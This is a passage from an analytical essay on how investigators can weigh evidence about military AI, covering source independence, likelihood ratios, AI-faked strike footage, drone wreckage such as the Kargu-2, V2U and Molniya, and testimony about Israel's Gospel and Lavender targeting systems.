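News organisations can create the same problem by working together. GIJN describes a joint investigation by the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and Local Call into recordings of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Someone who read the story in all three might mistake it for three separate confirmations. Coverage of Lavender has the same weakness, because the *Guardian* and *+972* both relied on testimony that a *+972* reporter had gathered from the same six intelligence officers. When several outlets carry a story, it suggests that several editors found it credible, which is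 some reason to believe it even though the number of witnesses hasn't changed.

Investigators check whether two sources are independent by tracing each back to whoever first had the information. If two articles share a mistake, such as a wrong date or the same unusual misspelling of a village's name, one probably copied the other, or both copied a third. Upload times can show who could have copied whom. Private chat groups make this tracing harder, because two people who seem to have posted separately may both have seen the same message first.

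A little probability makes the cost of copying clear. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false

To update a belief, multiply the odds before the evidence arrived by this ratio:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an air force has carried out 100 strikes and used AI to help choose the target in 20 of them. For a strike picked at random, the odds that AI was involved are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4, which is a 20 per cent chance. A newspaper then quotes an unnamed officer saying that software proposed the target. Suppose a story like this would follow 60 per cent of the strikes that used AI and 20 per cent of those that did not, because officers guess and reporters misunderstand. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3,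 and multiplying the original odds by 3 gives new odds of 3 to 4.

Counting the strikes gives the same answer. Of the 20 that used AI, 12 would produce such a story, as would 16 of the 80 that did not. Of those 28 stories, 12 would be true, or about 43 per cent. A story therefore more than doubles the probability that AI was used, from 20 per cent, but the story is still probably false.

Suppose a second newspaper reports the same thing. If it found a different officer with separate knowledge, and its story also has a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds rise to 9 to 4, or 69 per cent. If it rewrote the first story, it would have done so whether or not that story was true, so the second story has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 43 per cent. Someone who mistook the copy for independent evidence would put the probability at 69 per cent, and at 87 per cent after a second copy.

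Many real cases fall in between. The second newspaper might interview the same officer but also check his rank and the dates of his posting. These checks would rule out some ways the first story could be wrong, but not others, such as the officer repeating office gossip. If investigators assign the extra checking a ratio of 1.5, the probability rises to 53 per cent.

The weak point of this calculation is the prior odds, which outsiders seldom know. The first newspaper story would raise the probability to only 14 per cent if the prior odds were 1 to 19, but to 75 per cent if they were even. Investigators who disagree about whether AI was used may interpret the evidence in the same way but start from different assumptions about how often the military uses it, so it would help if they stated those assumptions.

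Even without reliable numbers, the likelihood ratio is a good test of whether evidence bears on a claim. OHCHR describes an item as relevant if it makes a fact more or less probable, which means its likelihood ratio is not 1. A crater usually fails this test for claims about targeting software, because it would look the same however staff had found the target. Some official denials fail it too. Central Command said there was no indication of AI in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, then said it had no way of knowing. A command that keeps no record of AI use would find no indication of it whether or not AI was used, so the first statement was very weak evidence against AI use.

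### Fabricated footage

OHCHR put a fake satellite image, made with an AI program, on the cover of the 2020 Protocol. Such fakes have since become much easier to make, and they now appear while attacks are still under way.

On 23 June 2025 Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran. A short clip that looked like security camera footage showed the prison gate blowing apart. Israel's foreign minister shared it, and news organisations used it. In October the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, concluded that the clip was AI-generated and that a network of fake accounts on X had posted it, apparently during the attack. In February the ICA Section on Archives and Human Rights (2026), a body of archivists, listed a report on another campaign, which used AI to misrepresent Iran's protest movement.

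The Evin clip is a difficult case because the strike was real. Analysts noticed that the scene closely resembled an older photograph of the gate. A fake built from a real photograph can pass a geolocation check, since the walls and trees are in the right places. Satellite images of the damage would confirm the attack but not the authenticity of the clip. Investigators therefore have to authenticate a video separately from the event it seems to show.

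To spot AI video, the BBC looks for visual inconsistencies and watermarks, traces the source and asks experts, according to GIJN's summary. These checks are much better at exposing a fake than at confirming that a video is genuine. A watermark from an AI company is strong evidence that its software made or altered the clip, but a missing watermark means little because some programs don't add them and people can crop or damage them. Visible glitches, such as a wall that changes shape between frames, become rarer as the software improves. Compression by social media platforms can distort the scores that detection programs give, so a score is best treated as a reason to investigate further.

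Finding the source is slower and usually more convincing. An investigator can ask the person who filmed a strike for the original file and the clips from just before and after it. Footage from other people helps a great deal if they stood in different places, because a forger would have to make the smoke, shadows and timing agree from every angle. As with newspaper stories, sources count separately only if they are independent, so twenty accounts posting the Evin clip supplied one piece of evidence.

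Convincing fakes also make it easier to dismiss genuine footage. A military that doesn't want to discuss a video can suggest that AI made it. The investigator then needs the saved original and its chain of custody to answer that claim.

For claims about military AI, forged documents may be a bigger problem than forged videos of explosions. Anyone can make a plausible screenshot of a targeting program in a few minutes, and few outsiders have seen a real one. Investigators can compare a suspicious video of a street with the street itself, but they often have nothing public to compare with a screenshot of classified software.

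### How sure can anyone be about AI?

The standards above were written for questions such as who bombed a house and whether civilians died. The results below apply those standards to the seven levels of claim about AI. These results are rough judgements about typical cases, and a good leak or a frank official could improve any of them.

| Level of claim | What outsiders can realistically establish | Main obstacle |
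|---|---|---|
| 1. The system exists | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Militaries may keep software built in-house secret |
| 2. A military acquired it | Proof beyond reasonable doubt, given a contract and evidence of delivery | Contracts often describe software vaguely |
| 3. The military deployed it | Reasonable grounds, or better if officials confirm it | Staff may have tested the system without relying on it |
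| 4. Staff used it in the campaign | Reasonable grounds, given official statements or independent witnesses | Witnesses may know only their own unit |
| 5. Staff used it in this strike | Usually no more than a possibility | The strike file is secret, or nobody recorded the use |
| 6. It affected the outcome | At best a single-source claim in most cases | Outsiders don't know what staff would otherwise have done |
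| 7. The model behaved in a given way | Very little without its inputs and outputs | The military or the vendor holds the records |

The drop after level 4 comes partly from multiplying probabilities. Suppose an investigator is 95 per cent sure that a military deployed a system, 80 per cent sure that staff used it in the campaign if it was deployed, and 50 per cent sure that they used it in the strike in question if they used it in the campaign. Multiplying the three gives a 38 per cent chance that staff used the system in the strike, so the claim is more likely false than true even though each step looked reasonable.

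The raid at Barisha seems to reach level 6, but the public evidence for Maven's part in it comes from one source, Katrina Manson's book. If Airwars graded claims about software as it grades claims about deaths, it would probably grade this one "weak" because it has a single source, though the claim could still be true. An article based on the book would not change the grade, but testimony from a member of the raid's staff who saw the detection on a screen could raise it.

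A criminal court may be able to establish more than reporters can, because some investigators have legal power to demand records and compel witnesses. That power is less useful when the state that holds the files refuses to cooperate. The court may also not need to decide whether a program put the garage on the list. Judges could convict a commander if prosecutors proved that the commander knew the garage was an ordinary repair business and ordered the attack anyway.

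## What can a weapon's wreckage and footage show about its autonomy?

Physical evidence can establish more about drones than about most other military AI, because a drone carries its software with it. If the warhead fails to explode, investigators may recover the computer, the camera and sometimes the code. Software that proposes buildings as targets, by contrast, runs on servers that outsiders never see.

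Investigators have to distinguish three questions: whether the weapon could select or follow a target by itself, whether anyone switched that function on for this attack, and whether the software chose what the weapon hit. Similarly, a cruise control button in a crashed car shows what the car could do, but not whether the driver was using cruise control at the time.

Following a target, as the "last mile" guidance did in the invented garage strike, also differs from selecting one. Software selects a target by comparing the camera's picture with the kinds of object it has learned to recognise. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes AI that helps with recognition, tracking and the last stretch of navigation. Such systems typically do not find, select and attack a target without help.

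### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In April 2019, forces allied with Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in eastern Libya, attacked the capital, Tripoli. Turkey backed the government there, which went on the offensive in March 2020. The government's weapons reportedly included the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor drone made by the Turkish company STM. The drone dives on a target and explodes.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya monitors the arms embargo on the country for the Security Council. Two sentences in its 548-page *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) later became famous. The Panel wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating soldiers. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets" without a data link to the operator,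 which gave them "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

This wording does not establish that a drone attacked the soldiers autonomously. The "or" leaves open whether the attacking drones were ordinary piloted ones, and "remotely engaged" fits a piloted drone at least as well as an autonomous one. "Programmed" comes closest to claiming that someone had switched the function on, but the sentence ends by describing a capability. Neither sentence gives a date, a place or a victim.

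The sourcing is also hard to assess. One footnote for the Panel's whole account of how the fighting changed lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank papers, the Panel's own analysis and social media commentary, without indicating which of them supports the sentences about autonomy. The Panel said it relied on corroborated evidence and kept to the highest standard of proof it could achieve while the pandemic restricted travel. Aviation Week's *UN*, a news article about the attack, traced the claim to a single confidential source, but the footnote citing such a source belongs to the Panel's next sentence, which is about jamming.

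The Panel's formal finding was about supply. Its table of embargo violations lists Turkey as responsible for transferring the Kargu-2, identified on 27 May 2020. The same table lists the Harpy, an older Israeli loitering munition that homes in on radar signals without an operator. The Panel also credited drones and autonomous weapons with helping to defeat Haftar's air defence systems, which use radar. So some of what it called autonomous may have been radar homing, which existed long before modern image recognition, though the text doesn't make this clear.

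Hardly anyone noticed the passage until late May 2021, when Zachary Kallenborn wrote about it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. His key sentence, quoted in a story by the American broadcaster NPR that the AI Incident Database has copied, was conditional and said that "If anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be the first known case. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) first stated that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers, and only then added "if confirmed". NPR's headline, as republished in Connecticut Public's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* (2021), says that such a drone "was used in combat", but the page's web address still refers to a "first battlefield killing".

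Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) pointed out that the Panel had not specified whether anyone died. An analysis by The Verge, which the ICRC reprints in its casebook, made the same point and added that a person can fly the Kargu-2 manually. But The Verge took "significant casualties" in the Panel's next paragraph to mean losses among Haftar's forces, when the phrase describes the air defence systems.

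*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), states that the age of autonomous warfare has arrived, but qualifies this with "Or so it would seem." It also notes that people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The Lieber Institute's legal analysis, *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone*, notes that the Panel did not find any unlawful use of the drone.

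People may well have died in these attacks, since convoys have drivers. But the report doesn't establish that a Kargu-2 killed them or, if one did, that no one was flying it. The report is good evidence that the drone reached the government's forces and reasonable evidence that they used it in the campaign, which is level 4 on the seven-level scale. It does not connect the autonomous mode to any particular strike.

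### What the parts of a drone show

Ukrainian investigators have much more hardware to examine. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency revealed the components of the V2U, a Russian attack drone it had found on the Sumy front. The agency called the drone's ability to search for and select targets its key feature (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The V2U's Chinese-made minicomputer contains a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia module fast enough to run image recognition on board.

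The module shows that the designers wanted to process a lot of data in flight, which they could have wanted for several reasons. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that many companies use Jetson computers, including the Western drone makers Helsing and Skydio. A camera and a fast computer also let a drone navigate by comparing the ground below with stored photographs. The V2U has only one satellite navigation module, which suggests that its designers expected jamming. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* says the drone "presumably" navigates this way.

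Finding a camera and an Nvidia Jetson computer in a drone's wreckage is strong evidence that the drone had more than a simple autopilot. But it barely helps distinguish a drone that recognises terrain from one that recognises tanks, because both need the same parts.

The V2U also has a modem with a Ukrainian mobile phone SIM card. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia's AI-powered V2U strike drone* reports that operators can use the phone network to take manual control, watching through the drone's camera. A V2U could therefore leave the same wreckage whether a pilot flew it into a truck or it selected the truck itself.

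Some accounts of the same drone claim more autonomy than others. SMG Conferences' *AI-enabled Russian loitering munition built on Nvidia, Sony, Intel components* quotes Ukraine's sanctions portal, which lists "automatic targeting possible". Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast* describes the minicomputer and processor, then states that this configuration lets the drone identify and attack targets without human intervention. That conclusion needs evidence about the software as well as the parts.

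The same caution applies to other Russian weapons. In *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, Tyson reports that a Ukrainian official called the MS001, a version of the Iranian-designed Shahed drone, a "digital predator" that identifies its own targets. A Jetson module alone would not confirm this. When Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) announced a Jetson in the new S-71 cruise missile, it said only that the module "may indicate" AI, which is about as much as its presence can show.

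The same announcement mentions a passive radar seeker on the Geran-2, Russia's version of the Shahed. A drone with this seeker could home in on whichever Ukrainian radar was transmitting, and so select a target without image recognition. An investigator who looked only for AI chips would miss this kind of autonomy.

"Autonomous" can also refer to navigation alone. *Ukraine finds US-made navigation sensor inside Russia’s new jet-powered drone* (Katola, 2026) reports, citing Ukrainian intelligence, that a sensor in the jet-powered Geran-4 reduces gyroscope drift and improves the drone's "autonomous navigation accuracy". The sensor helps the drone determine its position. *Geran-4’s On-Board Computer* (Militarnyi, 2026) reports that more than three-quarters of the computer's electronic components are American-made, which matters for sanctions but doesn't show what the computer does.

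The table sets out what each kind of finding can contribute.

| Finding | Could software select a target? | Was the function on? | Did it choose what the weapon hit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and fast processor | Possibly, but navigation by sight needs the same parts | No evidence | No evidence |
| Stored terrain images | Weak evidence, since their main use is navigation | No evidence | No evidence |
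| No control antenna and no radio signals | Weak evidence | Software was probably flying the drone, perhaps only to a preset point | No evidence |
| Code and a trained model that recognise particular objects | Strong evidence | Only if the settings for that flight survive | Weak evidence |
| A log of detections and steering commands, with camera frames | Strong evidence | Strong evidence | Strong evidence, if the log covers the last seconds |

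### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The most complete public case so far comes from the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone, flew towards a petrol station there. It failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

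Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation that relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic specialists. The Molniya drones carried cameras and Jetson Orin modules but no antennas for contact with an operator. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Officials said its module was unencrypted, so experts could view the terrain images on it and read code showing which kinds of object the drone was trained to attack. They concluded that an operator had sent the drone to the petrol station, where the software was supposed to pick a final target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone was trained to recognise propane tanks.

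This evidence is much stronger than a parts list. Without a radio link, a remote pilot could have steered the drone only through a fibre-optic cable, which some drones in Ukraine trail behind them. Investigators can check for this by looking for the cable's spool. If the experts read the code correctly, the drone could select a target.

But a drone can also fly to a preset point without a pilot and without recognising anything there. A log of what the software detected during the drone's final approach would help to rule this out, but neither Meduza nor The Insider describes one. The direction of flight doesn't help much, because the tanks were at the petrol station and a drone heading for the tanks would have followed much the same path as one heading for the station.

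The evidence also may not all come from the drone that killed the three people. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two drones that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed a Jetson in each. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the article. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* says experts could read modules both from the fatal attack and from intact test drones. If the code came from an intact drone, applying it to the fatal one assumes that both ran the same software. They probably did, but an army testing a system may well change the software between flights.

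Even in the Ukrainian account, the software did not choose what the drone hit. The drone was meant to reach a propane tank, but it failed to get around a building and hit a wall, killing the three people. A human pilot might have made the same mistake. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians. That description can be accurate even though the targeting function did not pick the victims.

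If the officials are right about the module, the case reaches level 5, the use of AI in a particular strike. It arguably also reaches level 6, since software flew the drone into the wall, though it's harder to say what would have happened if a pilot had been flying it.

Other outlets repeated the finding with varying confidence. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) states it as fact in the headline, while Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) attributes it to Ukraine ("mener Ukraina" means "Ukraine believes"). All these stories rest on the same newspaper investigation, so they count as one source. An independent laboratory with a copy of the module's memory could provide a second source.

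### Reading attack footage

Most published first-person attack videos are ground recordings of what the drone transmitted to its operator by radio. A video that continues until impact therefore shows that the drone was still transmitting, unless it used a cable or someone recovered the footage from its memory. It doesn't show that the pilot's commands were getting through, because video and control signals often use separate channels. A drone with no transmitter, like those in Zaporizhzhia, sends back no video, so the attacks with the least human control may leave the least footage.

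A drone's picture can break up just before a hit because jamming cut the link and software took over, or because the radio signal faded when the drone dropped behind a building or a hill. Viewers often assume the first, but the second also happens to piloted drones. A short gap is weak evidence of autonomy because a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres a second. If the link fails half a second before impact, only 14 metres remain and momentum will carry the drone that far. A longer gap would be better evidence, especially if a second drone filmed the first one turning to follow a moving vehicle after its link had failed. Investigators would still need to show that both the video and the control signal had gone.

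A tracking box, the rectangle that some videos show around a target, suggests that software was following the target but doesn't show who chose it. Meduza reports that armies have so far used machine vision at scale only to lock onto a target after an operator has chosen it. Several boxes with labels such as "truck" or "person" suggest that the software was also recognising objects, but an operator may still have selected one of them. Somebody could also have added the boxes while editing the video. The full recording is more useful than a clip because it may show a cursor moving to the target before the box appears.

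A drone's movements in the last seconds of an attack are at best weak evidence that it used tracking software. Such software tends to hold the target near the centre of the picture through a smooth dive, but a skilled pilot can do the same, and stabilisation software smooths piloted flight. Suppose 30 of 100 attack videos come from drones that used tracking software, and a smooth dive appears in 90 per cent of those and 60 per cent of the others. There would then be 27 smooth dives with tracking software and 42 without it, so seeing a smooth dive would raise the probability of tracking software from 30 per cent to only 39 per cent.

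Reaction time may be more informative. People need roughly a fifth of a second to respond to something they see, and the radio link adds a delay, so a remote pilot's correction should take at least five frames to begin in a video with 25 frames a second. If a vehicle swerves unpredictably several times and the drone begins to correct within two frames each time, a remote pilot is unlikely to be steering it. Editing, dropped frames and lucky anticipation can all make this test unreliable. A valid positive result would show that software was following the vehicle, but a person could still have chosen the target.

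### Who gains from the word "autonomous"?

Manufacturers have reasons both to claim autonomy and to deny it. The Independent reported STM's claim that the Kargu used machine learning to "select and engage targets". After the UN report attracted attention, the company denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The marketing is some evidence of capability, although sellers exaggerate. The denial is only weak evidence against it, because a company facing headlines about killer robots would probably deny the capability even if the drone had it.

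The Molniya, a drone used by Russia, shows how enemies can end up promoting the same claim. On 1 July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said that a Molniya with only a camera and a computer had attacked a Ukrainian site. In InternetUA's *"This Is a Bad Sign"* (2026), a report in Ukrainian, he describes fully autonomous navigation, target search and attack as the direction of development. Two days later, *Russia Is Using Autonomous Molniya Drones En Masse* (Kostenko, 2026), also in Ukrainian, attributed to him the claim that Russia was already using the autonomous version on a large scale.

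*Without Communication or Outside Control* (2026), from the state-funded Russian outlet Life.ru, turned a Ukrainian adviser's first warning into praise for Russia's arms industry. The article was repeating the adviser's claim, so its agreement with him adds no evidence, although agreement between enemies usually counts as good evidence because they rarely want to help each other.

Companies that sell defences also benefit from claims that a drone uses AI, because shooting down a new AI weapon is better advertising than shooting down a cheap drone. sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) reports that Ukrainian forces first shot down these drones in late June, and names the two models of General Cherry interceptor they used. The article is still useful because it also names the Ukrainian units involved, which investigators can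 contact.

Ukraine's government has its own mixed incentives. Reports of Nvidia chips in Russian weapons strengthen its case for tighter sanctions. But its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that Ukraine is also testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. No one has reported deaths from those tests. Fedorov's statement is better evidence of what Ukraine is testing than a Russian accusation would be, though he may be partly boasting.

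A statement carries more weight when it is awkward for whoever makes it. Nvidia confirmed from the reporters' photographs that the modules in the Russian drones were Jetson Orins, although it would presumably prefer not to find its products there. It also denied selling them in Russia and said it could not track every resale. The confirmation is more convincing than the other two statements, but it identifies only the computer.

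## What can people who used the systems tell us?

Investigators cannot recover targeting software from a strike site as they can from a drone, so they usually have to ask the staff who used it. For Gaza, most of these accounts come from *+972 Magazine*, a left-leaning Israeli outlet, and its Hebrew-language sister site Local Call, mainly from their reporter Yuval Abraham.

An officer who approved strikes can describe the checks he made and the orders he received. He may know only from a briefing or office talk how often the software was wrong or what another unit did with its results. It therefore matters whether a witness did something, saw it or heard about it.

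### The Gospel

+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* appeared in November 2023, in the second month of the war. It drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. They said the Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, recommended targets almost automatically, including the homes of suspected junior Hamas members.

Some of the seven knew more about earlier wars than about this one. A security official who had attacked targets in previous operations said the army did not regularly mark the homes of junior members in his time. He added that "to my understanding" it could now mark all of them. He knew the earlier practice first-hand but was inferring the current one.

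Another witness had worked in the Targets Administrative Division, which the army set up in 2019 to produce targets faster with AI. He said staff prepared targets automatically, followed a checklist and had no time to look deeply into each one. He was describing his own work, but it is unclear whether he did it during this war. The phrase in the headline came from a former intelligence officer, who also said that a person looks over every target before an attack, if only briefly.

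The best evidence that the army used the Gospel is its spokesperson's announcement on 2 November 2023 that the system used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". This establishes level 4, use in the campaign, without relying on anonymous witnesses. Earlier that year Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said that an AI-based machine produced 100 targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, whereas the army had once produced 50 a year. Kochavi may have been boasting, but he had no reason to invent a story that would discredit the army.

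The article also suggests that the Gospel may explain why the army did not run out of targets. By 10 November the army had attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day. In earlier wars, according to intelligence sources, the air force had run out of worthwhile targets at 100 to 200 a day. Later reporting supports part of this explanation. According to two people cited in an NZ Herald article, the army turned to the Gospel when its stock of targets ran low. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. In that account, the prime minister asked why the air force had hit 1,500 targets and not 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets.

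But an army can also find more targets by loosening its definition of a target. In the first five days, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets were what the army calls "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings, which an army can find without AI. The witnesses described both faster software and looser rules, but none could say how many of the 15,000 targets came from each.

### Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

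*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), the investigation that made the system famous, appeared on 3 April 2024. It draws on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served during the war and had used AI to produce targets. Five of them appear under the letters A. to E. The *Guardian*'s report has the same six witnesses, because *+972* shared their accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024).

According to the officers, the process began when the army decided, after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, to allow attacks on any member of the group's military wing in their home. It had previously allowed such attacks only on senior commanders, and it did not know who the junior members were. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants, and staff chose the rating above which a person became a possible target.

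About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's results by hand and reportedly found 90 per cent of them correct. The army then let officers adopt the list without looking at the intelligence behind each name. An officer confirmed that the target was a man, since Hamas has no women in its military wing, and the name went into a tracking program called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted staff when the man entered his family's home. Another program estimated how many civilians were inside, and if the number was within the current limit, the air force could bomb the house.

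The table sorts the main statements by how the officers knew them and by the highest level of claim each could support if true.

| Statement | How the officers knew | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The army relied heavily on Lavender in the first weeks | All six had worked with targets that AI produced | 4 |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four officers gave this figure, which they could have seen on a screen or heard from colleagues | 4 |
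| A check took about 20 seconds | B. made dozens of these checks a day | 4 |
| The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target | A. and B. worked in target operation rooms under such limits | None, since people set the limits |
| One officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative | He did it himself | 4 |
| The army bombed a home when the target was out | Three officers said they witnessed such a case | 5 at most, for a strike that nobody has identified |
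| The training data for Lavender included civil defence workers | A source had worked with the team that trained it | 4, though it also bears on level 7 |

The 20-second figure comes from B.'s description of his own work and covers only the check that the target was a man. Many retellings suggest it covers more, but B. said that permission to bomb was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage". Other officers confirmed that there was no other check on the target's identity, but the time is B.'s own estimate.

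Even so, the figure shows why the army might have wanted such a short check. At 20 seconds per person, checking 37,000 people takes about 206 hours, so ten officers could finish in about two ten-hour days. At an hour per person, they would need about a year of ten-hour days.

The figure of 37,000 is the number of people marked, not the number of strikes or deaths. B. called it a peak and said the number changed whenever staff moved the threshold. He said that on days when staff ran short of targets, they attacked people with lower ratings, and that the wider definition at times included police officers and civil defence workers.

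The officers gave different figures for permitted civilian deaths. A. said the limit was 20 for most of his service. B. said it was 15 in the first week, then five, then higher again. But he also said that they attacked almost without considering civilian deaths in that first week. These accounts can be reconciled if the limit kept changing or if staff ignored it at first. The reported numbers were far higher when the target was a senior commander. One source said the army authorised killing about 300 civilians in an attack on Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's brigade in central Gaza.

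The sources disagree more seriously about timing. E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. But the army reportedly gave its sweeping approval for Lavender after about two weeks, and another source said the list grew to tens of thousands a few weeks into the war, when ground troops entered Gaza. If E. is right, the bombing of junior militants ended at about the time Lavender's list came into general use. E. may have worked in a unit that stopped early, or may have misremembered the dates. This disagreement deserves more attention because it affects how many strikes Lavender could have contributed to.

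One officer said he had personally authorised the bombing of "hundreds" of homes belonging to alleged junior operatives whom Lavender had marked. On its face, his account reaches level 5, because he was describing strikes he approved himself. But without a date or an address, nobody can match it to a particular house.

The officers also said that the army had stopped its usual checks after strikes on junior targets, so they did not know how many civilians each strike killed or whether it killed the target. Abraham nevertheless writes that thousands died "because of the AI program's decisions". This is a level 6 claim, and supporting it would require knowing whom the army would have bombed without Lavender. The best support is B.'s account of people who became targets because staff lowered the threshold, but it was staff who made that change, under pressure from superiors who demanded more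 targets.

### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published their answer to the *Guardian*, in which they describe Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. Under their directives, analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful, and commanders must weigh the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians. The IDF also deny outright having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

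The military has not disputed that Lavender exists. GZERO Media reported that it did not deny this to CNN, and UPI (2024) reported that a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended the use of Lavender four days after the investigation appeared. A system that helps analysts during a war is at least at level 3, deployment. In its answer to the *Guardian*, the military did not say how many people were in the database or how long a review took, and it did not mention software that tracks people to their homes. A spokesperson might leave out such details whether or not the officers' account was accurate, so the omissions do not confirm that account.

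The IDF's statement that it uses no AI system to identify "terrorist operatives" or predict who is one is hard to reconcile with an earlier lecture by one of its own officers. In 2023 the head of the AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, told an audience at Tel Aviv University about a system that finds "dangerous people" by comparing them with known militants. He said the army had used it in 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. The military could argue that he was describing a different tool, or that a program which only ranks people for an analyst does not "identify" anyone. He too insisted that people made the final decisions.

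The dispute over human review may arise partly because the IDF described what its directives require, while the officers described what they did. A directive may require an independent examination, but staff under pressure may spend 20 seconds on it and record it as done. Researchers would need both the directive and records of actual reviews to settle the dispute.

Two statements that seem to conflict may both be true. The IDF said that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided, while three officers said that the army used unguided bombs against the junior targets Lavender had marked. An American intelligence estimate, which CNN reported in December 2023, put the unguided share at about 45 per cent. On that estimate, most of the munitions were guided, though not by an especially clear majority, and there were still many unguided bombs that could have been used against junior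 targets.

### Evidence since 2024

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four of the Israeli military's digital tools, including Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?". It confirmed that the military was using a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does, which supports level 3, but it could not confirm any other technical details. It also said it had not been possible to document when and where the military used the tools, so its research does not support level 5 for any of them.

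This analysis partly relies on the same material as the original investigation. Human Rights Watch used media reports and a 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, which is probably the lecture Abraham had obtained. Human Rights Watch and Abraham also both used a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the unit's commander, which describes a "target machine" much like Lavender. The lecture and the book are good evidence because the speaker and Sariel produced them before the war and wanted to promote the technology, but each is still a single source, however many investigations use it.

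In May 2024, Human Rights Watch itself found data that the military had apparently posted by mistake in the source code of its evacuation information website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and gave population figures for each, which matched a census about ten years old. It also included information on civilians' movements and the number of attacks. Human Rights Watch could not determine for certain where the data came from or what it was for, but thought it appeared to relate to monitoring evacuations and projecting civilian harm.

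This fits what Abraham's sources said about estimating civilian deaths. They said a program took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had left. If a house once held ten people and half the neighbourhood had gone, the program would count five. But if all ten had stayed and eight displaced relatives had moved in, a bomb would endanger 18. With a limit of 15, staff would approve a strike that the true number would have ruled out. One source said the army had bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

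United Nations figures support the officers' claim that the army often bombed families at home. Abraham cites UN data showing that 6,120 people, more than half of those killed in the first month, came from 1,340 families. The figures would look the same if analysts had picked every house by hand, so they support the officers' account of the bombing much more than their account of the software.

Noah Sylvia, an analyst at RUSI, a British defence think tank, changed his mind because of the testimony. In early 2024, before the investigation appeared, he thought it unlikely that even the Israeli military was using AI with so much sophistication and autonomy (RUSI, *Gaza civilian deaths test Israel's AI precision claims*, 2024). A few months later, in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, he wrote that the reports on Lavender had challenged many assumptions, but warned that nobody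 could fully judge the reports without access to the systems. His change of mind shows that a sceptical specialist found the officers credible, but he had no new evidence of his own.

Two years later, legal analysis still went beyond what the factual record had established. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Kurz (2026) interviewed Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about an analysis that found that Lavender violated international humanitarian law. Lawyers can reach such a conclusion by assuming that the reported facts are true, but it does not make those facts more certain.

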